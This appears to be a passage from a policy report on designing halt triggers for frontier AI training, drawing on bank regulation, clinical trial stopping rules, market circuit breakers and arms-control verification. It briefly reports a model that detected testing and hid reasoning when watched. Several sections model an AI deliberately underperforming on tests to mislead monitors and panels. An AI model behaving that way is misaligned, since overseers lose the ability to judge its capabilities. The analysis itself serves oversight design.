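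### Bank capital and the law of 1991

In the 1980s, American supervisors let many insolvent savings and loan associations, which specialised in home loans, stay open in the hope that they would recover, a practice known as forbearance. Owners with nothing left to lose often took bigger risks, and the eventual clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In response, Congress tried to solve the commitment problem by taking away some of the supervisors' discretion. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 requires them to act when a bank's capital falls below set ratios.

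Capital is roughly what would be left for a bank's owners if it sold its assets and paid its debts, so it measures how much the bank can lose before depositors are at risk. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-based ratio gives riskier assets more weight. The main thresholds today are:

| Category | Total risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
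| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a recovery plan and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Supervisors must take stronger measures, such as ordering a sale of shares or replacing managers |
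| Critically undercapitalized | Set by a separate measure: tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Same measure | Supervisors must normally take control of the bank within 90 days |

Banks must also meet two further risk-based ratios, and missing any one of the ratios puts a bank in a lower category. The steps are much closer to a bright line than anything WHO uses, because supervisors must act even if they would rather wait. They still have some choice about which measures to take, and they can postpone the final one if they and the deposit insurer agree that another course would be better.

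In 2011, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how the law had worked during the financial crisis. Every bank that went through these steps because of low capital and then failed still caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of the banks' assets, the losses were similar to those at failed banks that had not gone through the steps. The auditors explained that capital falls only after a bank has recognised its losses, and suggested adding triggers that would respond sooner. Their comparison probably understates the law's value, because it leaves out banks that raised capital early to avoid the restrictions.

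Banks and supervisors could also defeat a fixed threshold by adjusting the figure measured against it. IndyMac, a large California mortgage lender, received $18 million from its parent company in May 2008. Its supervisor allowed it to count the money as if it had arrived by March 31, according to the Treasury Department's inspector general. That kept IndyMac in the "well capitalized" category on paper, but the bank failed on July 11.

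### Silicon Valley Bank

At the end of 2022, ten weeks before it failed, Silicon Valley Bank was far above the thresholds for "well capitalized", without any leniency from its supervisor. Its risk-based capital ratio was about 16% and its leverage ratio about 8%.

The bank had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and their prices fell as rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold until they matured had lost about $15 billion in market value, almost as much as its parent company's equity of about $16 billion. Banks record such bonds at cost under accounting rules, so the loss did not appear in the capital ratios. On March 8, 2023, the company announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the morning of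 March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank.

The bank never crossed a threshold, so the steps required by the 1991 law never began. The official ratio left out a loss that anyone could have calculated from the bank's published accounts. A harness that understates an AI model's ability has a similar effect. The ratios also measure a bank's ability to absorb losses and are a poor guide to how quickly its depositors might leave. Likewise, a trigger based on hacking ability would not halt training of a model that had become dangerous through persuasion or biological knowledge.

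Supervisors' judgment failed as well. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had identified problems with how it managed interest-rate risk and cash but were slow to force it to fix them, partly because they felt they needed more evidence. The capital rules did not prevent them from acting earlier, but the bank's passing score may have made earlier action harder to justify. The review can't show how they would have behaved without that score.

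### Stopping boundaries in drug trials

Researchers running a large drug trial may have to stop it early if the drug harms patients, or if it works so well that withholding it from the control group would be wrong. They cannot stop at the first striking result, because checking the data repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a drug has no effect and they check the data five times, each time using the usual test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

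Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, two American statisticians, published a solution in 1979. Let Z be the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, so a larger Z is harder to explain by chance. With K equally spaced checks, the trial reaches its boundary at check k if:

|Z| ≥ C × √(K/k)

For five checks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, C is 2.04. The boundary starts very high and falls as data accumulate:

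| Share of the data collected | Boundary for Z | Chance of a result this extreme at that check if the drug has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 40% | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 60% | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 80% | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 100% | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

An early result therefore has to be overwhelming, while the last check is almost as lenient as a single test, whose boundary would be 1.96. The same problem would arise if developers tested many saved copies of a model against a bright line. If each monthly test had an independent 5% chance of a false halt, a safe model would have a 46% chance of at least one false halt in a year.

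An independent data and safety monitoring board usually checks a trial's results against these boundaries. Its members see the results for each group, which are hidden from the trial's investigators. The board recommends whether to continue, and the sponsor makes the formal decision.

### The Women's Health Initiative

One of the best-known trials to be halted early was part of the Women's Health Initiative, funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Researchers gave 16,608 women past menopause either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo, mainly to see whether the hormones prevented heart disease, and planned to follow them for about 8.5 years. The trial's monitoring board reviewed the data every six months, using O'Brien-Fleming stopping boundaries for several diseases. It also used a global index, which combined heart disease, breast cancer and six other outcomes, to judge whether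 the hormones did more harm than good overall.

In late 1999, after five reviews, the board saw small but consistent signs of harm to the heart and blood vessels. No boundary had been reached and the trial continued, but in 2000 and again in 2001 the board had the researchers tell participants that heart attacks, strokes and blood clots had increased, and that the overall balance of benefits and risks was still uncertain.

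At the tenth review, on May 31, 2002, the test statistic for breast cancer was 3.19 in the direction of harm, past the boundary of 2.32. The statistic for heart disease was still within its boundary. The global index, at 1.62, also pointed towards harm. The board weighed the cancers, heart attacks, strokes and clots against fewer hip fractures and possibly fewer colorectal cancers, and recommended stopping. The National Institutes of Health agreed, and in July the researchers told participants to stop taking the pills, after an average of 5.2 years.

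The published results showed about eight extra cases of invasive breast cancer a year for every 10,000 women taking the hormones, and about 19 extra serious events in total across the global index. Doctors have since argued about how far the findings apply to women who start treatment soon after menopause, but that dispute does not show that stopping the trial was a mistake.

The boundary ensured that the board could not overlook a strong signal of breast cancer or dismiss it as chance. The board still had to decide whether that harm outweighed the benefits, because a statistic for one disease couldn't settle that question. But it had accepted the boundary before seeing the data, so it would have found it hard to explain continuing the trial.

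By early 2004, the initiative's trial of oestrogen alone had reached no stopping boundary, and the board was divided over whether to stop. The National Institutes of Health ended the treatment that February anyway, mainly because it increased strokes and did not benefit the heart. As with mpox, an official with the power to decide could act even though the panel was divided.

AI developers could copy the board's independence and its regular reviews, but they would not have the same kind of evidence. The board counted actual cancers and strokes, and compared thousands of treated women with thousands who took a placebo. An AI panel would have no comparison group, and it should not wait for even one serious case of the harm before acting.

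### Trading halts in the United States

Stock exchanges come closest to a purely mechanical halt. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US exchanges stop trading shares for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops trading for another 15 minutes. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., but a 20% fall at any time closes the market for the day. Nobody has to judge whether the index has fallen far enough, because computers calculate it continuously from public prices.

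American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. The first thresholds were set in points and went out of date as the index rose. In 1988 the lower threshold of 250 points was about 12% of the index. By October 27, 1997, the exchanges had raised it to 350 points, but that was only 4.5%. The Dow fell that far in mid-afternoon that day, and trading stopped for half an hour. Less than half an hour after trading resumed, the index reached the second threshold of 550 points, and the market closed early, down about 7%. Regulators switched to percentages the next year, and the present levels date from 2013.

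The 7% halt was triggered on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the index did not fall by 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges, brokers and investors concluded the following year that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed trading. Its members had helped run or design the system, and nobody can observe what prices would have done without the halts. Still, the exchanges halted and reopened trading on schedule four times within ten days, and nobody had to argue over whether the fall was serious enough.

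### China's four days

China introduced its own version on January 1, 2016. A fall or rise of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended the day's trading. On January 4, the first trading day, the index reached both thresholds in the early afternoon. On January 7 it fell 5% within about 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% within a minute or two, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

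The China Securities Regulatory Commission said the rule was not the main cause of the fall but had not achieved its purpose. It described a "magnet effect", in which some investors sold early because they saw the threshold approaching, which pushed the index towards it faster. This is plausible, because only two percentage points separated the short halt from the closure, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. It isn't proven, because bad economic news and expected share sales were also driving prices down that week.

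The American thresholds are six and seven percentage points apart, which gives traders more time between halts. The Chinese market also moved by 5% in a day far more often than the American market, so an ordinary bad day could trigger a halt meant for emergencies.

A developer that saw its scores approaching a bright line could behave like those investors. It might bring forward the most valuable stage of training, or use the model heavily while it still could. The rule would then speed up dangerous work just before the halt. This is more likely if the developer can see its score between official tests and knows when the next test is due.

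### When each kind of trigger worked

Fixed triggers worked best when the reading was immediate and the halt was short. A trading halt lasts 15 minutes, so exchanges can tolerate an unnecessary one. A developer would lose far more if a leading AI model were stopped for months, so it would have a much stronger reason to contest the reading. A share index is also hard to dispute because it is calculated from public trades. A score for an unreleased AI model is more like a measure of bank capital, which depends on accounting choices and on figures the bank prepares.

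A threshold also has to be far enough from normal conditions, and someone has to update it to keep it there. The American exchanges had to replace points with percentages, and the Chinese threshold was too close to everyday movements from the start. Bank thresholds had the opposite problem and were often crossed only after most of the damage was done. A threshold for halting AI training could likewise be triggered too easily or too late.

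Expert committees did best when they met on a schedule and received the evidence without having to ask for it. The Women's Health Initiative's board saw new data every six months whether or not anyone suspected a problem. WHO's Ebola committee depended on an official to convene it and on affected governments for much of its information, and both had reasons to hold back. An AI panel would by default be in the Ebola committee's position, because developers hold the evidence and are often the first to be able to tell that a meeting is needed.

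Having an option short of a full halt also helped. The trial's board could warn participants in 2000 while it waited for more data. WHO's committee asked for an intermediate alert in January 2020, as the Ebola reviewers had recommended in 2015. When governments amended the regulations in 2024, they instead added a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing emergency.

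## Ways to combine a score with a panel

The board that oversaw the Women's Health Initiative used both a fixed boundary and its own judgment, and an agreement to halt AI training could do the same. Its drafters would have to settle what happens when the score and the panel disagree, or when the panel reaches no conclusion.

### Who has to act for training to continue

There are five main designs. They differ most in what it takes for a run to continue once the model's score has crossed the line:

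| Design | What has to happen for training to continue after a crossing |
|---|---|
| The score only convenes the panel | Nothing, unless the panel meets and votes to stop the run |
| The score halts training until the panel clears the model | The panel has to vote to clear it |
| The panel may tighten the line but not loosen it | The parties have to amend the agreement |
| Either may halt | The parties have to amend the agreement, and the panel must not object |
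| Both must agree to halt | Nothing, unless the panel also votes to stop the run |

Using the score to convene the panel has much the same effect as requiring both for a halt, because either way the run stops only if the score crosses the line and the panel finds the model too dangerous. But a panel convened by a score may know little about the model when it first meets. A panel that can tighten the line after examining a model has much the same power as one that can halt a run. But a tighter line applies to every developer, so the panel can't use it against one company alone.

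The default outcome when a panel doesn't decide matters, because the panel may be short of staff, time or agreement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed American framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staffing.

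The default also determines what happens when experts are unsure. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If a panel gave the same answer, training would stay stopped under a rule that requires the panel to find the model safe, but would continue under a rule that requires it to find the model dangerous.

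### Error rates of the combined designs

In the earlier error model, the ungamed test missed 16% of dangerous models and the panel under pressure missed 25%. If m is each trigger's chance of a miss and their errors are independent, the combined chance is:

Either may halt: m(test) × m(panel) = 0.16 × 0.25 = 4%

Both must agree: 1 − (1 − m(test)) × (1 − m(panel)) = 37%

False halts work the other way round. They add up when either may halt, and both triggers have to make the same mistake when both must agree:

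| Trigger | Missed crossings, model at +1 | False halts, model at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 16% | 16% |
| Panel alone, under pressure | 25% | 0.4% |
| Either may halt | 4% | 16% |
| Both must agree | 37% | Under 0.1% |

Requiring both the test and the panel to call for a halt misses more dangerous models than using either alone, because a developer has to get past only one of them. Letting either one halt training adds almost no false halts beyond those the test alone would cause, because a panel under pressure to let training continue hardly ever stops a safe model.

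Which is better depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one model in ten is dangerous, letting either the score or the panel halt training does less expected harm whenever failing to halt a dangerous model is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a false halt.

Suppose a score halts training until the panel clears the model. If the panel uses the same standard to clear a model as it would to stop one, the final errors are the same as when both must agree to stop it. The rule still misses 37% of dangerous models, and 16% of safe ones are halted until the panel clears them. Under a stricter standard, where the panel may clear a model only if its reading is below −0.6, comfortably on the safe side, the rule misses 20% of dangerous models and the panel leaves fewer than 1% of safe ones halted.

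Most of the remaining misses are models whose test scores never crossed the line, so the panel never considered them. If the panel may also stop a run that passed the test, missed crossings fall to 8%, and about 1% of safe models stay halted. This catches nearly as many crossings as letting either the score or the panel halt a run on its own, with far fewer lasting false halts.

However, this assumes that pressure on the panel stays the same after training stops. A developer with thousands of idle chips would probably push harder. If the pressure on the clearing decision doubled, missed crossings would rise to 25%, the same as for the pressured panel alone, and the halt's only benefit would be the delay.

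### When the test and the panel make the same mistake

The test and the panel are unlikely to err independently, because panel members will read the test results and often the same transcripts. Let ρ be the correlation between their random errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. When either may halt, the chance of a missed crossing becomes:

P(missed crossing) = Φ₂(−1, −0.67; ρ)

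Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ both fall below the values given. Here it is the probability that the score and the panel both miss a crossing, which rises from 4% when ρ is 0 to 9% when ρ is 0.5 and 12% when ρ is 0.8. If their errors are identical, it reaches 16%, the same as using the score alone. Requiring both to agree before halting misses fewer crossings as the correlation rises, falling from 37% to 25%, because the two triggers then miss many of the same models.

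A model that deliberately does badly on tests creates another kind of shared error, because its low score also misleads a panel that relies on that score. Suppose gaming lowers the test score by 0.5, and the score makes up 80% of the panel's reading. If either the score or the panel could halt training, the combination would still miss 15% of dangerous models, even with independent random errors. If the panel used only its own evidence, such as monitoring records and interviews with staff, the share missed would fall to 8%.

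### The European Union's presumption

The EU's compute threshold also leaves room for judgment, though it imposes duties on developers rather than stopping training. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption that it has "high-impact capabilities" and belongs in the systemic-risk category. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it.

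The developer can then try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. They include testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The developer can ask for a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after the Commission designates the model.

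The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as benchmark results, the kinds of input the model accepts and how many people use it. A crude number can work reasonably well here, because experts can exempt a harmless large model and catch a dangerous small one.

The same arrangement would be harder to run as a halt trigger. A developer wrongly placed in the EU's category has to do extra work, but it can keep training while it argues. If the presumption stopped the run, every rebuttal would become urgent and expensive, and the Commission would face much more pressure to accept it. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, but the developer could still go on training.

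Anthropic has proposed a similar compute threshold for American law, with added financial conditions. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Officials would review the criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic wants capability thresholds to eventually replace the compute threshold. The financial conditions would spare universities and small firms, but they would also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model until someone changed the conditions.

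### Stopping first and investigating afterwards

*Coordinated Pausing*, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, is closer to a real halt. A developer whose model failed its tests would stop work on that model, stop training and deploying similar ones, restrict access to those already in use and stop publishing related research. It would then isolate the failed model and work out why it had failed.

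Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In another, developers agree among themselves to pause. In a third, they all hire one auditor, who tests their models and tells the other developers when one fails. Sharing an auditor might reduce the risk of breaking antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. In the strongest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

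The proposal leaves the danger threshold open because it should be very high, since a pause is so disruptive, but not so high that dangerous models pass. Setting it is harder because one model's failure would require every developer in the scheme to pause related work. If five developers each tested a safe model with the 16% false-halt rate used above, and the errors were independent, there would be a 58% chance that at least one model failed. Requiring a panel to confirm each failure would reduce that chance to below 1%, but many more dangerous models would pass. Developers would also have to agree on which models are "similar", a question the proposal leaves to later research.

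OpenAI's 30-minute rule follows the same sequence on a smaller scale. Staff should pause an activity unless they can show that an alert is false. Software inspects a model's activity at every token, and automated investigators examine anything suspicious. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of a concern arising, so a run could continue for about an hour after that.

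The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. After August 7, OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, a substantial expense for a company.

Someone still has to stop the run, however, and training continues if the staff on duty disagree or fail to act. A timer could reverse that default by pausing the run unless staff recorded a reason to continue. OpenAI's September guidelines include a weaker version, an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. But acknowledging an alert is much easier than showing that it is false, so a busy engineer could prevent the pause without investigating.

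### Amodei's thresholds and waiting period

Amodei's November essay proposes five legislative principles. Two of them combine fixed conditions with official judgment, in almost opposite ways. One would let authorities block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This goes further than Anthropic's June policy framework, which proposed a power to block or deter deployment.

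An agency would presumably set the capability levels, or at least decide when a model had reached them. But the proposal allows authorities to block training without requiring them to do so. Training would stop only if the model crossed a threshold and lacked the required safeguards, and an official then chose to act. In the error model, this resembles requiring the score and the panel to agree, which misses the largest number of dangerous models. A law could avoid this weakness by making the developer wait for a licence once its model reached the threshold.

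Another approach is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The wait would begin without any finding of danger. An agency could extend it substantially, but the agency's inaction would not let the developer proceed early. Someone would still have to decide whether a model was "significantly" more capable, and a developer might release many small improvements to avoid the label.

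Anthropic's trial lasts 14 days from the end of training and applies to models that advance the frontier. During that time, the company can still use a model for security and safety research if it has found the model safe to use internally, Mynavi News reports. This gives researchers time to study the model before Anthropic uses it to help build a successor. But Anthropic decides which models qualify and can end the trial at any time.

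Members of the AI Futures Project welcomed the waiting period but thought it too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. The delays for white-collar work are probably longer because each new generation has to wait in turn. These are medians from a speculative model with wide uncertainty, and the first estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

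Lifland also estimated that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thought the real figure was slightly higher. Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), had called the same delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, because a company that postpones a run can lose much of its lead while its researchers continue to find better methods. The same applies to a halt trigger that stops only one run.

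The group's main objection is to relying on judgments of safety at all. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares planning to stop once a model looks dangerous to waiting to brake until a car is near a cliff. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on contestable judgments while developers pressed them to approve, and might treat some companies more leniently than others.

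The risk that an auditor will give way is a good argument against depending on a panel alone. It is a weaker argument against a panel that can only add to a fixed delay, because the delay would stand even if the auditor gave way. Lifland accepts that governments should be able to block training, even though disputes over their judgments seem unavoidable, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products. thezvi also worries about enforcement. The leading developers already test their models and bring in outside testers, so a law that requires testing and auditing will change little unless a bad result has consequences.

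*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable, without waiting for evidence of danger. An independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on such research. Larsen and Dean's own rough estimate is that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid phase of AI progress by a year. The cap would need no capability test, but the auditor would have to decide which research makes models more capable and which makes them safer, and much work does both.

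Another option is to keep the threshold but make the consequence milder than a halt. Fist, Khan and colleagues favour this approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* if slowing down becomes necessary. Under their proposal, crossing a threshold for automated AI research would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. A false alarm would then do less harm than if it halted training, so the threshold could be lower. But a developer could keep training the model that had crossed it.

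### A number that rival states can agree on

The choice of trigger is harder for a joint project run by rival states. Suppose the United States and China run a project together, and a panel votes to halt a training run that American engineers are leading. If the Chinese members supplied the deciding votes, American officials may suspect that Beijing wanted the delay. Adding members from third countries helps only if both sides believe they are neutral. A test score doesn't depend on how either country's members vote, and the two governments can agree on the threshold before either knows whose work it will stop.

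In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They still disagreed about compliance, because each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. Waves travel more easily through the rock beneath the main Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada, so a magnitude of 6.1 implies roughly 490 kilotons under a common formula for Nevada but about 160 under one for the Soviet site. In the 1980s the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the estimates were too high. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site. The treaty entered into force in 1990, after they agreed on better ways to check compliance.

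The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 avoids disputes over the size of an explosion by banning all nuclear explosions. It is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 specific countries, eight of which have never ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. But its monitoring network already operates and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

Computers in Vienna combine signals from stations around the world to detect and locate each event, and analysts correct the results. A screening program then sets aside events that are clearly natural. For example, it sets aside an event that was almost certainly more than 10 kilometres deep, because that is too deep for a nuclear test. Surface waves that are strong relative to the waves that pass through the Earth's interior also point to an earthquake. North Korea's first tests produced unusually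 strong surface waves, which put them close to the original screening line. Seismologists then developed a more cautious line.

The screening program only narrows the list of events that might have been bombs. Under the treaty, the member states make the final judgment. They all receive the data and can add their own intelligence. This doesn't require an international panel to accuse a government, or any government to accept a foreign panel's conclusion.

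Once the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is in force, a state that suspects a nuclear test will be able to request an on-site inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve it within 96 hours. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 reluctant members can block an inspection. After the inspectors deliver a progress report, due within 25 days, the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to stop it.

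Inspections are easier to start under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where one state's demand to inspect another goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours. Even so, no state is known to have demanded an inspection this way since the convention took effect in 1997. One likely reason is that a government has to accuse another openly and may be accused in return. An automatic score could avoid these accusations by triggering a halt without a complaint from anyone.

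A test score is much easier to manipulate than a seismic record. Stations in many countries record the same earthquake, and the country where it happened can't change their readings. An AI test runs on the developer's computers, with a harness that someone has to choose, so rival states would need to run the test together, or each run its own version and use the higher score.

### The draft agreement from MIRI

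Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to prevent the creation of AI far smarter than humans, have drafted a treaty that limits training compute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also argue that numerical limits avoid disputes over the meaning of words, and cite the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests as a precedent.

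The draft sets three bands for new training runs:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing before it starts |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions that a technical body may allow |

The ban in MIRI's draft treaty starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold, so a model could far exceed the treaty's limit before European law presumed that it posed a systemic risk. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above the proposed limit. They accept many false halts because they believe one missed crossing could be irreversible, but they describe their numbers as guesses that need further study. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability roughly threefold each year, so the draft also restricts research into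 them.

In the middle band, the developer must report its code, data and planned compute before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site can each refuse the run or demand changes, so training starts only if both approve. The technical body may then monitor the run, inspect saved copies of the model and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour.

The national vetoes seem to work against caution once a run has started. The United States and China form the first Executive Council, and each can veto decisions of the technical body. Read literally, this would let either government cancel a pause in its own country's training. The draft could prevent this by requiring both governments to agree before a pause ends.

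Changes to the thresholds have a similar problem. The head of the technical body can change them immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the council approves it. A state that disliked a tighter limit could withhold approval and wait for the old limit to return. If an emergency limit stayed in force until both states agreed to loosen it, withholding approval would no longer help the state that wanted to train.

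### One clause and a disputed score

Suppose two rival states run a joint project and set up a panel of nine. Each state nominates three members, and they choose the other three together. Their charter contains this clause:

> Training stops within 24 hours if the upper end of the 95% interval for the model's score on the agreed hacking test reaches 50%, or if the testers cannot produce a valid score within 14 days. A dispute about the score does not delay the halt. Training restarts only when six panel members, including at least one nominated by each state, find in writing that the model cannot break into well-defended systems unaided. Any five members may also stop a run, whatever the score.

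The model completes 92 of the test's 200 tasks, a score of 46%. The 95% interval runs from about 39% to 53%, so training stops. Engineers from State A, which is leading the run, object to eight of the successes. They say the model used passwords that the testers had left in the system by mistake. If those eight counted as failures, the score would be 42% and the top of the interval 48.8%, and training would have continued. Under the clause, training stays stopped while the panel investigates the objection.

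The panel reads the transcripts and finds that the engineers are right about five of the eight attempts. In the other three, the model saw the passwords but broke in by another route. The corrected score is 43.5%, with the top of the interval at 50.4%. If the panel had rejected one more attempt, the top would have been 49.9%. If a corrected score could restart training, the decision would have depended on that one transcript, and the members from each state would have had a strong reason to read it differently. Here a correction cannot restart the run, so they have less reason to fight over the transcript and must consider what the model can do.

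At the first vote, the three members nominated by State A and the three chosen jointly support clearing the model, but the three from State B refuse. Training remains stopped because none of the six votes in favour comes from State B. State B's members say they can't trust a test with passwords left exposed in it. The panel orders a new test of 400 tasks, which testers from both states build and run together. The model completes 160, a score of 40%, and the upper end of the interval is 44.8%.

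Because a model may fail a test deliberately, the panel doesn't rely on the new score alone. It also examines monitoring records and asks specialists from both states to get the best performance they can from the model. The specialists fail to break into a well-defended system with it. One member from State B then changes position, and the panel clears the model by seven votes to two.

State B could have kept refusing, though in a joint project this would usually hurt both states, because both lose the model. But if State B were secretly training its own model, it could use the panel to hold its rival back, so the clause would be safe to sign only if each state could check the other's data centres. Removing the requirement for a vote from each state would prevent this, but State B might then leave the project the first time its members lost a vote. The clause also sets no date on which training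 restarts automatically, because State A would then only have to wait.
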